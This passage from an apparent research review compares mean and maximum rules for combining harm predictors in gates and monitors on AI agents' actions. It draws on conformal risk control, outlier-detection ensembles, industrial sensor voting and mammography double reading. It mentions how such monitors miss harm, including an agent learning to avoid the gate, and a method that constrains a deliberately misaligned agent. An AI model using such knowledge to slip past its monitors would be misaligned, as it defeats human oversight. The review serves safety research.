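The gate improved safety in the digital tasks for every agent, though two agents lost between 4 and 9 points of completion. In the household tasks, safe success rose for one agent and fell for the other three. With the gate, the models processed about 6 times as much text in the digital tasks and about 3 times as much in the household tasks.

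Optional predictions helped less. In the digital tasks, they lowered the safety score for two agents and raised it for two. Agents asked for a prediction in only 25–47% of these tasks. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the recorded rate at which the change corrected an unsafe action never exceeded 20%.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B. When they reversed every prediction, so that the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 but completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The safety score alone would therefore wrongly rank the reversed gate above the original. Most proposed actions were probably harmless, so the reversed gate blocked most of them and left the agent few chances to do harm.

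Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text also raised the safety score, by 3.5 points, and lowered completion by 10.5 points. The researchers take this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on the content of the predictions. It is weaker evidence than the reversal, because the gate still received the original judgement of whether the action was risky, and the agent lost only the advice on how to revise a blocked action.

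In another test, the gate ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result. This was no safer than using predictions, with a safety score of 84.7 and a completion score of 78.3. Even a correct judgement of one step can't prevent harm that builds up over later steps, so combining several predictors to judge each step more accurately might not help much.

Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict which of the next few actions in recorded tasks would break a safety rule. Several caught a much smaller share of the violations in later actions than in the current one, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions were harmless. Some less accurate models detected distant risks more consistently than more accurate ones. Such differences might make an ensemble useful, but only if its members don't all miss the same violations.

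### An untested combination

The guardrails in both studies used one harm predictor at a time, so neither study took the maximum over several. Chen and colleagues tried six language models as the predictor, and Zhao and colleagues paired one agent with predictors from other companies. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues and from Gosmar and Dahl, who got mixed results from combining text classifiers.

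A gate that combined the four guardrails that labelled the WASP steps, blocking any step that at least one of them flagged as unsafe, would raise false alarms on at least 6.2% of safe steps, the highest individual rate. The rate could reach 18.4%, the sum of all four rates, if no two guardrails ever raised a false alarm on the same step. How many misses the gate would prevent depends on how often all four guardrails miss the same unsafe step, which can't be calculated from their separate accuracies.

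Even that test couldn't distinguish the maximum from the mean, because the guardrails gave only yes-or-no labels. A proper comparison would need graded predictions of harm for the same steps.

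## Selective prediction, outlier detection and calibration on labelled data

With graded predictions and correct labels for the same cases, researchers can count misses and false alarms at every threshold and compare the maximum with the mean without running an agent. Much of this work concerns classifiers that can abstain and detectors of unusual records, but the same methods apply to a gate on actions.

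### The risk-coverage curve

Raising a gate's threshold increases its coverage, the share of actions it allows, and usually also its risk, the share of allowed actions that do harm. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage. A score affects the curve only through the order in which it ranks the actions, so two scores can be compared without choosing a threshold for either.

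Suppose a test set has ten actions, three of them harmful. Ranked from safest to riskiest, the harmful actions come 4th, 9th and 10th by the mean score, and 7th, 8th and 9th by the maximum.

| Coverage | Risk with the mean | Risk with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | 14% | 14% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 22% | 33% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

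The maximum is better at 40% to 60% coverage, and the mean is better at 80% and 90%. Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Averaging the risk over all ten coverage levels gives 0.141 for the mean and 0.103 for the maximum. The maximum is better by this measure, but a designer who needs 80% coverage should still choose the mean.

### Learning when to abstain

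An ensemble of classifiers usually averages its members' probabilities for each label and abstains if the highest average is too low. It can instead abstain when its members disagree. The two rules can differ sharply. If five members each give a scan a 0.6 probability of showing a haemorrhage, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is zero. If three give 1 and two give 0, the mean is still 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.49.

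Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, trained a small network to predict when an ensemble's answer is wrong, instead of choosing one of these signals. They ran ensembles of three and five classifiers on medical images that the classifiers had not trained on, and labelled each answer as right or wrong. The network learned to predict these labels from the ensemble's confidence, which is the highest average probability, and the entropy of the average probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly over the classes.

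Across twelve sets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, this learned rule reduced AURC by 68.2% on average compared with a threshold on the ensemble's confidence. On three of the sets, the threshold rejected ambiguous images but none of those that the researchers classed as unlike the training data, while the learned rule rejected between 9 and 18 such images per set.

Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe the entropy as a measure of disagreement, but it is calculated only from the members' average prediction, so it can't distinguish the two haemorrhage examples. On a yes-or-no question it adds no information, because the confidence determines the entropy. Any improvement there must have another cause, perhaps that the network learned that some very confident answers were unreliable. The study shows that a learned rule can beat a fixed one, but not that disagreement between members causes the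 improvement.

Some of the improvements also rest on very few errors. On one set of head CT scans, AURC fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with five members. The published rates fit a test set of 30 images on which the ensemble made three mistakes. At the chosen thresholds, the learned rule rejected two images and the fixed rule rejected five, and each still accepted two wrong answers. Errors are also scarce in training, since an ensemble that is right 99% of the time makes only ten mistakes per thousand labelled images. A gate for rare harms would have even fewer examples to learn from.

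With enough examples, a network could learn from every member's prediction instead of two summaries of their average. It could then learn whether a lone high prediction usually indicates real harm, and whether that depends on which member makes it. Using the maximum as the risk score means assuming that a lone high prediction usually does indicate harm, equally for every member.

### Scoring a case by an upper quantile of its loss

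Disagreement and variance can both miss errors that come from a poor model rather than from noise or missing data. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to curved data. The line makes large errors in some places where the outcome varies little, so a variance-based score is misleadingly low there. They avoid this problem by training their loss-quantile score on the deployed model's actual errors.

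Suppose researchers want a score that the actual loss will exceed in at most 10% of cases. A second model predicts a distribution of possible losses for each case. On labelled cases that this model has not seen, the researchers find the percentile of the predicted distribution at which each actual loss fell, and then the percentile that 90% of these cases did not exceed. This is the 90th if the predictions are well calibrated, but it might be the 97th if the predicted losses are too low. The score for every new case would then be the 97th percentile of its predicted losses.

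A gate that accepts a case when this score is no higher than a tolerable loss guarantees that at most 10% of all cases will be both accepted and intolerable. It doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of accepted cases will be intolerable. If the gate accepts only 20% of cases, up to half of them could be intolerable without breaking the guarantee. Barreto and colleagues show that the share among accepted cases is also roughly within the limit when the calibration sample is large, and they offer a version that controls this share with high probability.

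The version that takes a quantile over many plausible fits is a softened maximum. By default, it uses roughly the median fit for a case at a typical distance from the training data, and even for the most unfamiliar case it leaves out the 15% of fits that predict the highest losses. Calibration comes afterwards, so if the pessimistic fits raised every case's predicted losses equally, calibration would cancel the increase by lowering the percentile. Only the extra pessimism about unfamiliar cases would remain, changing how the score ranks them.

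On 13 regression benchmarks, the score ranked risk effectively and reduced the frequency of large losses compared with standard heuristics.

### Averages and maxima in outlier detection

In the 2010s, researchers in outlier detection compared averaging detectors' scores with taking the maximum. Outlier detectors identify unusual records, such as fraudulent payments, usually without training on labels. Benchmark datasets have labels, but researchers use them only to evaluate the detectors.

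Aggarwal and Sathe explained the choice by dividing a detector's error into squared bias and variance in their chapter *Variance Reduction in Outlier Ensembles* (2017). Another chapter, *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles*, describes how the two combining rules affect each part. For detectors without labels, *Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection* (Rayana, Zhong and Akoglu, 2016) defines bias as the gap between a detector's expected output and the correct label, and variance as how much the output changes from one training set to another. Combining detectors reduces variance, but bias is hard to reduce in a controlled way without labels to measure it against.

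According to Zhao and Hryniewicki's summary, Aggarwal concludes that averaging detectors' scores reduces variance but can let poor detectors dilute the scores of good ones. Taking the maximum increases variance but can reduce bias, because it keeps the high score of a well-hidden outlier even when only one detector gives it one.

The variance of the maximum depends on how the detectors' errors are distributed. Suppose five detectors have independent errors with a variance of 1, so their mean has a variance of 0.20. If the errors are normally distributed, the maximum has a variance of 0.45, which is still less than that of one detector. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the maximum has a variance of 1.46. The maximum is therefore least reliable when detectors occasionally give extremely high scores to ordinary cases.

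*LSCP* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared the two rules on 20 datasets, using 50 detectors of one type that differed only in how many neighbouring records they compared each record with. It first put the detectors' scores on a common scale, because a detector with a wide range of scores would otherwise dominate the maximum. The table gives ROC-AUC, the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal record. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column averages the maxima of five groups of detectors.

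| Dataset | Average | Maximum | Average of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt | 0.510 | 0.638 | 0.606 |
| Letter | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Thyroid | 0.966 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Breastw | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.684 |
| Mean over all 20 datasets | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.776 |

The maximum had a higher ROC-AUC on 11 datasets and the average on 9, and over all 20 they were almost exactly equal. The differences were large on some datasets, but some of these favoured the maximum and others the average. They come entirely from ranking, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

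Outliers are rare in both datasets, at about 2.5% of the records in Thyroid and 1.2% in Satimage-2, but the better rule differed between them. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was higher for the average on Thyroid (0.40 against 0.29) and for the maximum on Satimage-2 (0.53 against 0.40).

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a method that chooses detectors separately for each new record. It finds similar training records and uses the highest score any detector gave each one as a stand-in for the truth. It then selects the detectors that agree best with these maxima and averages their scores for the new record. This method had the highest ROC-AUC on 13 of the 20 datasets, but its mean over all 20 was 0.776, the same as for the simple average of maxima, partly because it scored 0.429 on Wilt.

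The earlier study by Zhao and Hryniewicki recommends the opposite order, using the average as the stand-in and then taking the maximum of the selected detectors. Both papers justify their order by bias and variance, which suggests that this theory is too flexible to decide the question. The earlier study is also not independent evidence, because all its datasets are among the twenty used in the later one. In the earlier study, the maximum beat the average on six of the ten datasets. Of the ten methods compared, it was the best on two datasets and the worst on one.

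PyOD's *Model Combination*, a guide to a software library for outlier detection, lists the average, the maximum, the average of group maximums and the maximum of group averages, and uses averaging as its example of making detection more robust. A user needs labels to tell which rule suits a new dataset, so a developer with labelled harms can measure which one works best.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

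Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, also uses labelled cases to limit the error rate on future cases. *CORA* uses it in three steps to limit how often its phone agent carries out a harmful action.

1. Set aside n labelled actions that played no part in training the risk model.
2. Define a loss that can only stay the same or rise as the threshold τ rises. Here the loss L(τ) is 1 if the gate allows a harmful action, and 0 otherwise.
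3. Choose the highest threshold for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable rate of harm.

The added 1 counts the next action as a harmful one that the gate lets through. With 199 labelled actions and α at 5%, the threshold may let through at most 9 harmful ones, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. If α is 1%, the designer needs at least 99 labelled actions. With fewer, even a threshold that lets through no harmful actions fails the test, and the gate must block everything.

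The proof uses the threshold we would choose if we also knew the next action's label, which is the highest one that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 actions at or below α. The formula's threshold can't be higher than this, because the formula assigns the unknown action the largest possible loss. A lower threshold can't increase the loss. If the n + 1 actions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next action is no more likely to be harmful than any of the others. Its expected loss is therefore at most α.

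The method works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. It can't be applied directly to the risk plotted in the risk-coverage curve, because that risk can fall as the threshold rises. In the example with ten actions, the risk for the mean went from 25% to 12.5% and then up to 22%. *CORA* therefore counts harmful actions as a share of all proposals.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can give a threshold that is too lenient. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter alternative that keeps the error rate within the limit for all but a small fraction of calibration sets, but usually needs more data. With 199 actions and a 5% limit, an exact binomial bound at 95% confidence allows at most 4 harmful actions instead of 9.

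### What calibration leaves to the choice of score

This formula can set one threshold for the mean and another for the maximum, with the same guarantee for both. As in the earlier comparisons, the two scores can then lead to different decisions only if they rank actions differently.

For the ten labelled actions, the limit α determines which score lets a gate allow more actions. If α is 10%, the formula lets through no harmful action from the calibration set, so a gate on the mean can allow three of the ten actions and a gate on the maximum can allow six. If α is 20%, the formula lets through one harmful action, so the gate on the mean can allow eight actions and the gate on the maximum can allow seven. Both gates stay within the limit in each case.

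A designer who tries several scores should compare them on one labelled set and calibrate the best one on another. Otherwise, the chosen score may have performed well partly by luck on the same cases used to set its threshold.

The same formula can limit other errors, but the labels it needs may be hard to get. To limit misses to 5% of harmful actions, the calibration set must contain at least 19 harmful actions. If one action in a thousand is harmful, finding 19 requires labelling about 19,000 actions. Limiting false alarms to 5% of harmless actions requires only 19 harmless ones, though with more the result would depend less on chance.

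*CORA* avoids the shortage by limiting harm as a share of all proposals, but this limit can be too easy to meet. If only 0.5% of an agent's proposals are harmful, a gate with a 1% limit can allow everything. Something similar may have happened in *CORA*'s tests. On 150 harmful phone tasks, the unguarded agent AutoGLM had a harm rate of 3.58%, already below the 5% limit used in some of the experiments. *CORA*'s rate was slightly higher, at 4.37%.

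When a method controls only the rate of harm, its false-alarm rate depends on the quality of the score. *CORA* intervened unnecessarily at a rate of 19.23% on the harmful tasks and 0.42% on 150 benign ones. On *MobileRisk*, a public benchmark for phone agents, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones. For AutoGLM alone, the figures were 44% and 26%.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole conversation

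Schirmer and colleagues used the method to limit false alarms instead. Their monitor scores a language model's output at every step and raises an alarm as soon as one score exceeds a threshold, which amounts to using the maximum risk over time. When calibrating the threshold, they count a false alarm if any step of a safe output is flagged. A 5% limit therefore applies to the whole output, regardless of how many steps it has or how strongly their errors are correlated. This solves the earlier problem of a small false-alarm rate per step interrupting a large share of long tasks, but the stricter threshold may miss more harm.

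They tested the monitor on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the limits. The simple threshold detected failures about as often as a more complex method that trains a separate model for each step, and it detected them earlier. On average, it flagged wrong mathematics solutions about halfway through.

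The quality of the score mattered more than the method that turned it into alarms. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, a small language model, when a separate model scored each step, but only about half when the score was Mistral's own confidence in the words it wrote. The monitor also caught nearly all harmful outputs with a scoring model trained for that task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose safety model.

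Schirmer and colleagues found that the most informative way to summarise the language model's own confidence in a step was the probability of the step's least likely word. This favours a worst-case score, but the maximum is over parts of one output rather than over predictors. They leave combining several predictors to future work.

### When deployment differs from the calibration data

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which fails when an agent starts using new apps, when its successive actions depend on one another, or when it learns to avoid the gate. It also failed for the Swahili conversations described earlier, because the detector's false-alarm limit applied only to familiar conversations.

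Such changes affect the mean and the maximum differently. We can illustrate this with the earlier model of five independent members, in which each score has its own threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, by letting the predictions for harmless actions change after calibration.

| Change after calibration | False alarms with the mean | False alarms with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
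| The standard deviation of each prediction doubles | 21% | 48% |
| Every prediction rises by half its original standard deviation | 30% | 16% |

The maximum is more sensitive than the mean when members' scores become erratic, and less sensitive when the scores all drift upwards together. Members tend to disagree more in unfamiliar conditions, so a calibrated maximum may raise far more false alarms there than its designer expected. The extra alarms could be worth having if many of the unfamiliar actions are dangerous, but the calibration set provides no evidence about whether they are.

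*CORA* weights its calibration data to correct for changes in how often each app is used. If an app accounts for 10% of the calibration actions and 30% of actual use, each of its examples counts three times as much. The weights are capped to keep the result stable. *CORA* proposes the same correction for changes in devices, languages and screen layouts, and splits the data into blocks to reduce the effect of dependence between successive actions. Weighting assumes that the score means the same thing within each app as it did before. It can't correct for an app missing from the calibration data, or for an update that makes a familiar button dangerous.

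### Adjusting caution during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. Their system adjusts its caution after every action, according to whether that action did harm. An agent gives each available action a usefulness score U, and several weaker models, called overseers, score the same actions. One available action is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

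U − λ·Δ,

where λ is the level of caution and Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action lies from its score for the fallback. After each action, the system updates its caution:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the observed loss (from 0 to 1), α is the target for its average, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase from one harmful action.

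Adding up the updates over T actions gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT).

The average loss can therefore exceed α for long only if λ keeps growing. But once λ is high enough, the system always chooses the harmless fallback, so λ falls. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the system always chooses the fallback once λ reaches 10. With the settings above, λ can never exceed 10.95, so the average loss is at most 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the situations.

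On a modified set of programming tasks, the overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both settings.

The method learns from harm that has already happened, so it suits frequent, minor harms better than a single catastrophe. It also needs a safe fallback and someone to observe the loss after each action. Long harmless periods make the method less cautious, and in the basic update λ could even fall below zero, in which case the system would prefer the actions that worry its overseers most. Stopping λ at zero prevents this without weakening the upper limit on harm.

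Because Δ is a sum, this system resembles a gate on the mean. Suppose the overseers' scores are the predicted risks from the earlier five-member example and the fallback has a risk of zero. Action B, to which only one member assigns a high risk, has a penalty of 0.66, and C has one of 0.80. Using the largest difference instead of the sum would give B a penalty of 0.60 and C only 0.18. The argument for the limit on harm holds with either penalty, as long as every action except the fallback has a penalty above zero. The choice again affects only which useful actions the system gives up to stay within the limit.

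## Protection systems and screening programmes that act on any single alarm

Industry and medicine have long used the maximum rule. Some chemical plants shut down when either of two sensors alarms, and some breast-screening programmes call a woman back when either of two readers sees something suspicious. Most of these detectors give only a yes or no, so taking the maximum is the same as setting a low threshold on the mean vote. Experience with these systems therefore mostly shows the drawbacks of each threshold, which depend heavily on what follows an alarm.

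### One, two or three sensors

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank whose filling controls may fail, for instance by opening a valve at the wrong time. A separate safety system, which might rely on a level sensor, then has to stop the tank from overfilling. The sensor can fail without anyone noticing and then miss the next overfill. It can also raise an alarm when the level is normal and shut the plant down, which engineers call a spurious trip.

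Let λ be the yearly rate of unnoticed failures, s the yearly rate of false alarms, and T the number of years between tests. A dead sensor stays dead until the next test, so the chance that it is dead t years after a test is about λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval. The automation magazine Control Global derives this approximation and calls it good when λT is below 0.1.

If either of two sensors can stop the filling, the system fails only when both are dead. The chance of that is (λt)², where λ is each sensor's failure rate and t is the time since the last test. Over a test interval of length T, this averages (λT)²/3. Squaring the single sensor's average would give (λT)²/4. The true average is higher because each sensor is most likely to be dead just before a test, when the other is too. Under a two-out-of-three rule, any of three pairs of dead sensors disables the system, so the chance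 of failure is three times as high.

PTQ (2024), a magazine for oil refiners, gives formulas for both kinds of error and an example that corresponds to λ = 0.02, s = 0.01 and one test a year. It gives them only to explain how the rules differ, not to design real systems.

| Sensors that must alarm | Failure on demand | Spurious trips per year | Example: failure on demand | Example: spurious trips per year |
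|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | λT/2 | s | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 2s | 0.00013 | 0.02 |
| Two out of two | λT | 2s²/(3s + 2/T) | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 6s²/(5s + 2/T) | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

Compared with one sensor, the one-out-of-two rule makes a miss 75 times less likely and doubles the spurious trips. The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer misses and fewer spurious trips than a single sensor, but it requires two more sensors.

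If the filling controls fail once every ten years, using one-out-of-two voting instead of two-out-of-three prevents about 0.000027 overfills a year and adds about 0.02 spurious trips. That is worthwhile only if an overfill is at least about 740 times as bad as a spurious trip. Spurious trips stop production, and staff can make dangerous mistakes during the restart. Even so, the main standards for these systems, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, give no formula for the rate of spurious trips.

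### When the sensors fail together

These figures assume that sensors fail independently. A bad batch or a technician who miscalibrates every sensor can disable them all at once. Engineers represent this with the common-cause factor β, the share of a sensor's failures that it has in common with the others. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives these approximations, where p is one sensor's chance of failure on demand:

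- one out of two: (4/3)p² + βp
- two out of three: 4p² + 2βp

With p at 0.01 and β at 10%, the chance of failure rises from 0.00013 to 0.0011 for one out of two, and from 0.0004 to 0.0024 for two out of three. The standard's own formulas, presented in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), use the same common-cause term for both rules and would give two out of three a failure probability of about 0.0014.

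The term βp limits how much additional sensors can help. If any one of three sensors could stop the filling and their failures were independent, the probability of all three failing would be only 0.000002. But if 10% of failures still affected every sensor, adding the third would lower the total probability of failure only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Reducing β, perhaps by using sensors that work on different principles, would help far more than adding a third of the same kind.

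Shared faults also make voting less effective against false alarms. If 10% of false alarms affected all three sensors at once, the two-out-of-three system would have about 0.0012 spurious trips a year, four times as many as in the table but still far fewer than the 0.019 for a one-out-of-two system.

Engineers can estimate β from operating records. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues did this for the petroleum industry in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains a database of common-cause failures with the Idaho National Laboratory.

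### Two readers for each mammogram

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. The programme can recall a woman for further tests if either reader asks for it, or it can first settle disagreements by having a third reader decide (arbitration) or having the readers discuss the images (consensus).

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of records for 805,206 women in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and recalling everyone picked by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%. Arbitration lowered it to 4.08%. The second reader alone noticed 627 of the 7,055 cancers found. Compared with the first reader alone, two readers with arbitration found about 10% more cancers while recalling 14% fewer women. The extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade, so the benefit to patients may be smaller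 than the 10% increase in detection.

We can't tell from the English count how many cancers arbitration wrongly dismissed, but Norwegian records give an idea. *Screening-detected breast cancers* covers 1,033,870 screenings. Both readers flagged 2.1% of them as suspicious, and only one reader flagged another 5.3%. The screenings flagged by only one reader accounted for 1,326 of the 5,611 cancers found, so a programme that required both readers to agree would have missed nearly a quarter of the cancers.

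Consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 of the Norwegian screenings. Among these women, 117 later had an interval cancer (one that appears between screening rounds). Recalling all the women could have caught at most these 117 cancers early, or one for every 345 recalls. In this programme, settling disagreements by consensus lost little of the protection that the maximum would have provided.

A second reader's recalls find cancer much more often when nobody has yet dismissed them. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in 99,013 Dutch screenings, the second radiologist's recalls added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first found. They also added 530 false alarms, or about 6.5 for each extra cancer.

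Systematic reviews agree that double reading finds more cancers but disagree about whether arbitration reduces recalls. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined 17 comparisons of one reader with two. Double reading generally raised both detection and recall. With arbitration, the odds of detection rose by 2–15% and the odds of recall fell by 4–8%.

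The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) found that two readers with arbitration or consensus detected 37 more cancers per 100,000 screenings than one reader, with 48 fewer interval cancers. But it also estimated 443 more false alarms and between 1% fewer and 18% more recalls. The guideline panel rated this evidence weaker than the evidence on detection. It also noted that double reading helped more when the readers were less experienced. In some studies of very experienced readers, double reading increased false alarms even with arbitration or consensus.

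A false alarm may still carry information. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites earlier findings that women who have had a false alarm have a higher risk of cancer before or at the next screening. A programme can therefore use an alarm it has dismissed, for example by inviting the woman back sooner.

### Software as one of the readers

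*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that added a learned model to the two radiologists screening 15,356 women. A consensus meeting considered every case that any of the three flagged. The table compares all three readers with smaller combinations from the same data.

| Who reads | Cases flagged for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
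|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| Software alone | 1,223 | 424 | 102 |
| One radiologist and software | 1,848 | 704 | 110 |
| Two radiologists and software | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

Adding the software to two radiologists found ten more cancers, but also led to 861 more discussions and 139 more false recalls. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of one relatively slow-growing type. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Combining them helps because radiologists and software miss different cancers, though the extra cancers found are not all equally dangerous.

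The software alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists together, with far fewer recalls. One good detector can be a better choice than the maximum of two weaker ones. Lehnen and colleagues also tried a different cut-off for the software, which added some cases just below the old limit and removed some weak signs of calcium deposits. The software would then have flagged 1,759 cases containing at least 107 cancers, close to the result for one radiologist and software. This is some evidence that a looser threshold on one detector can do much of what a second detector does, but the researchers chose the new cut-off after seeing where the cancers were.

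A larger Swedish trial gave similar detection results. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a learned model read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with the model found 261, and all three found 269. In total, 10.8% of the women were flagged by at least one of the three, but the radiologists recalled only 3.1% after discussion. Diagnostic Imaging (2023) reports that replacing one radiologist with the model would add 1,562 discussions per 100,000 women without raising the recall rate.

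The discussion makes the maximum practical in these programmes, because a false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of expert time rather than leading to a hospital visit. The same would be true of an agent's gate if an alarm led to a closer check instead of an outright block.

Older detection software is an example of a poor added detector. In ten studies that Taylor and Potts reviewed, giving this software to a single reader had no significant effect on detection but raised the odds of recall by 9–12%. In a British trial of 28,204 women, summarised in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, one reader with software found as many cancers as two readers but recalled 3.9% of women instead of 3.4%.

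Newer software can also improve screening without acting as an extra alarm. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a learned model decided which mammograms needed two readers and which needed only one, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that, among more than 105,000 women, the programme with software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives interim figures of 2.2% recall with the software, 2.0% without it, and a 44% reduction in reading work.

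An observational study in Germany supports the same conclusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared 260,739 women screened with software support with about 202,000 screened without it. With support, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 screened, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences between the two groups of women may partly explain these results.

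### How people respond to frequent false alarms

All these figures assume that someone considers every alarm properly. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), participants worked on another task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of participants responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were genuine. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond when their patients' monitors had raised more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

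Such behaviour could cancel the maximum's advantage. In the earlier example with 10 harmful actions among 10,000, the maximum and the rule requiring two members to agree both flagged nearly all ten, but 1% of the maximum's alarms were genuine, compared with 20% of the two-member rule's. A reviewer who investigated a random 1% of the maximum's alarms would stop about 0.1 harmful actions on average, compared with about 2 for a reviewer who investigated a random 20% of the two-member rule's alarms. The loss should be smaller in practice because real reviewers can often see which alarms look serious.

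Tired reviewers may also miss the same cases. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes an English screening trial in which the second reader went through each batch of mammograms in reverse order, so that the two readers' concentration would lapse on different cases. This did not improve cancer detection.

### From sensors and readers to learned predictors

A designer can estimate something like β for an ensemble by taking the harmful actions that one member misses and finding the share that all the others miss too. In the earlier model of five members with a correlation of 0.5, one member missed 30% of harmful actions and all five missed 5.5%, so the share was 18%. It may be higher for people. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the average radiologist missed about 27 of the 115 cancers and both radiologists missed 10, a share of 37%. The true share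 is probably higher still, because the count leaves out cancers that both radiologists and the software missed.

For sensors, the estimate is useful because engineers know what a failure looks like and can test for it, for example by raising the level in a tank to see whether the alarm sounds. Screening programmes learn about many of their misses within a few years, when interval cancers appear. But a learned predictor can pass every available test and still fail on an unfamiliar input, and other members trained on the same data may fail on the same input. For such inputs β could be close to 1, and five members would then protect little better than one.

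*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that the software needed a new threshold. Similar models in an ensemble might all have drifted in the same direction.

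These screening trials also combine one learned model with human readers, who learned from different experience and can examine the images again, so they don't test the maximum over several learned models. The experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closer to such a test, and in it the maximum of five guard models did no better than a single model.
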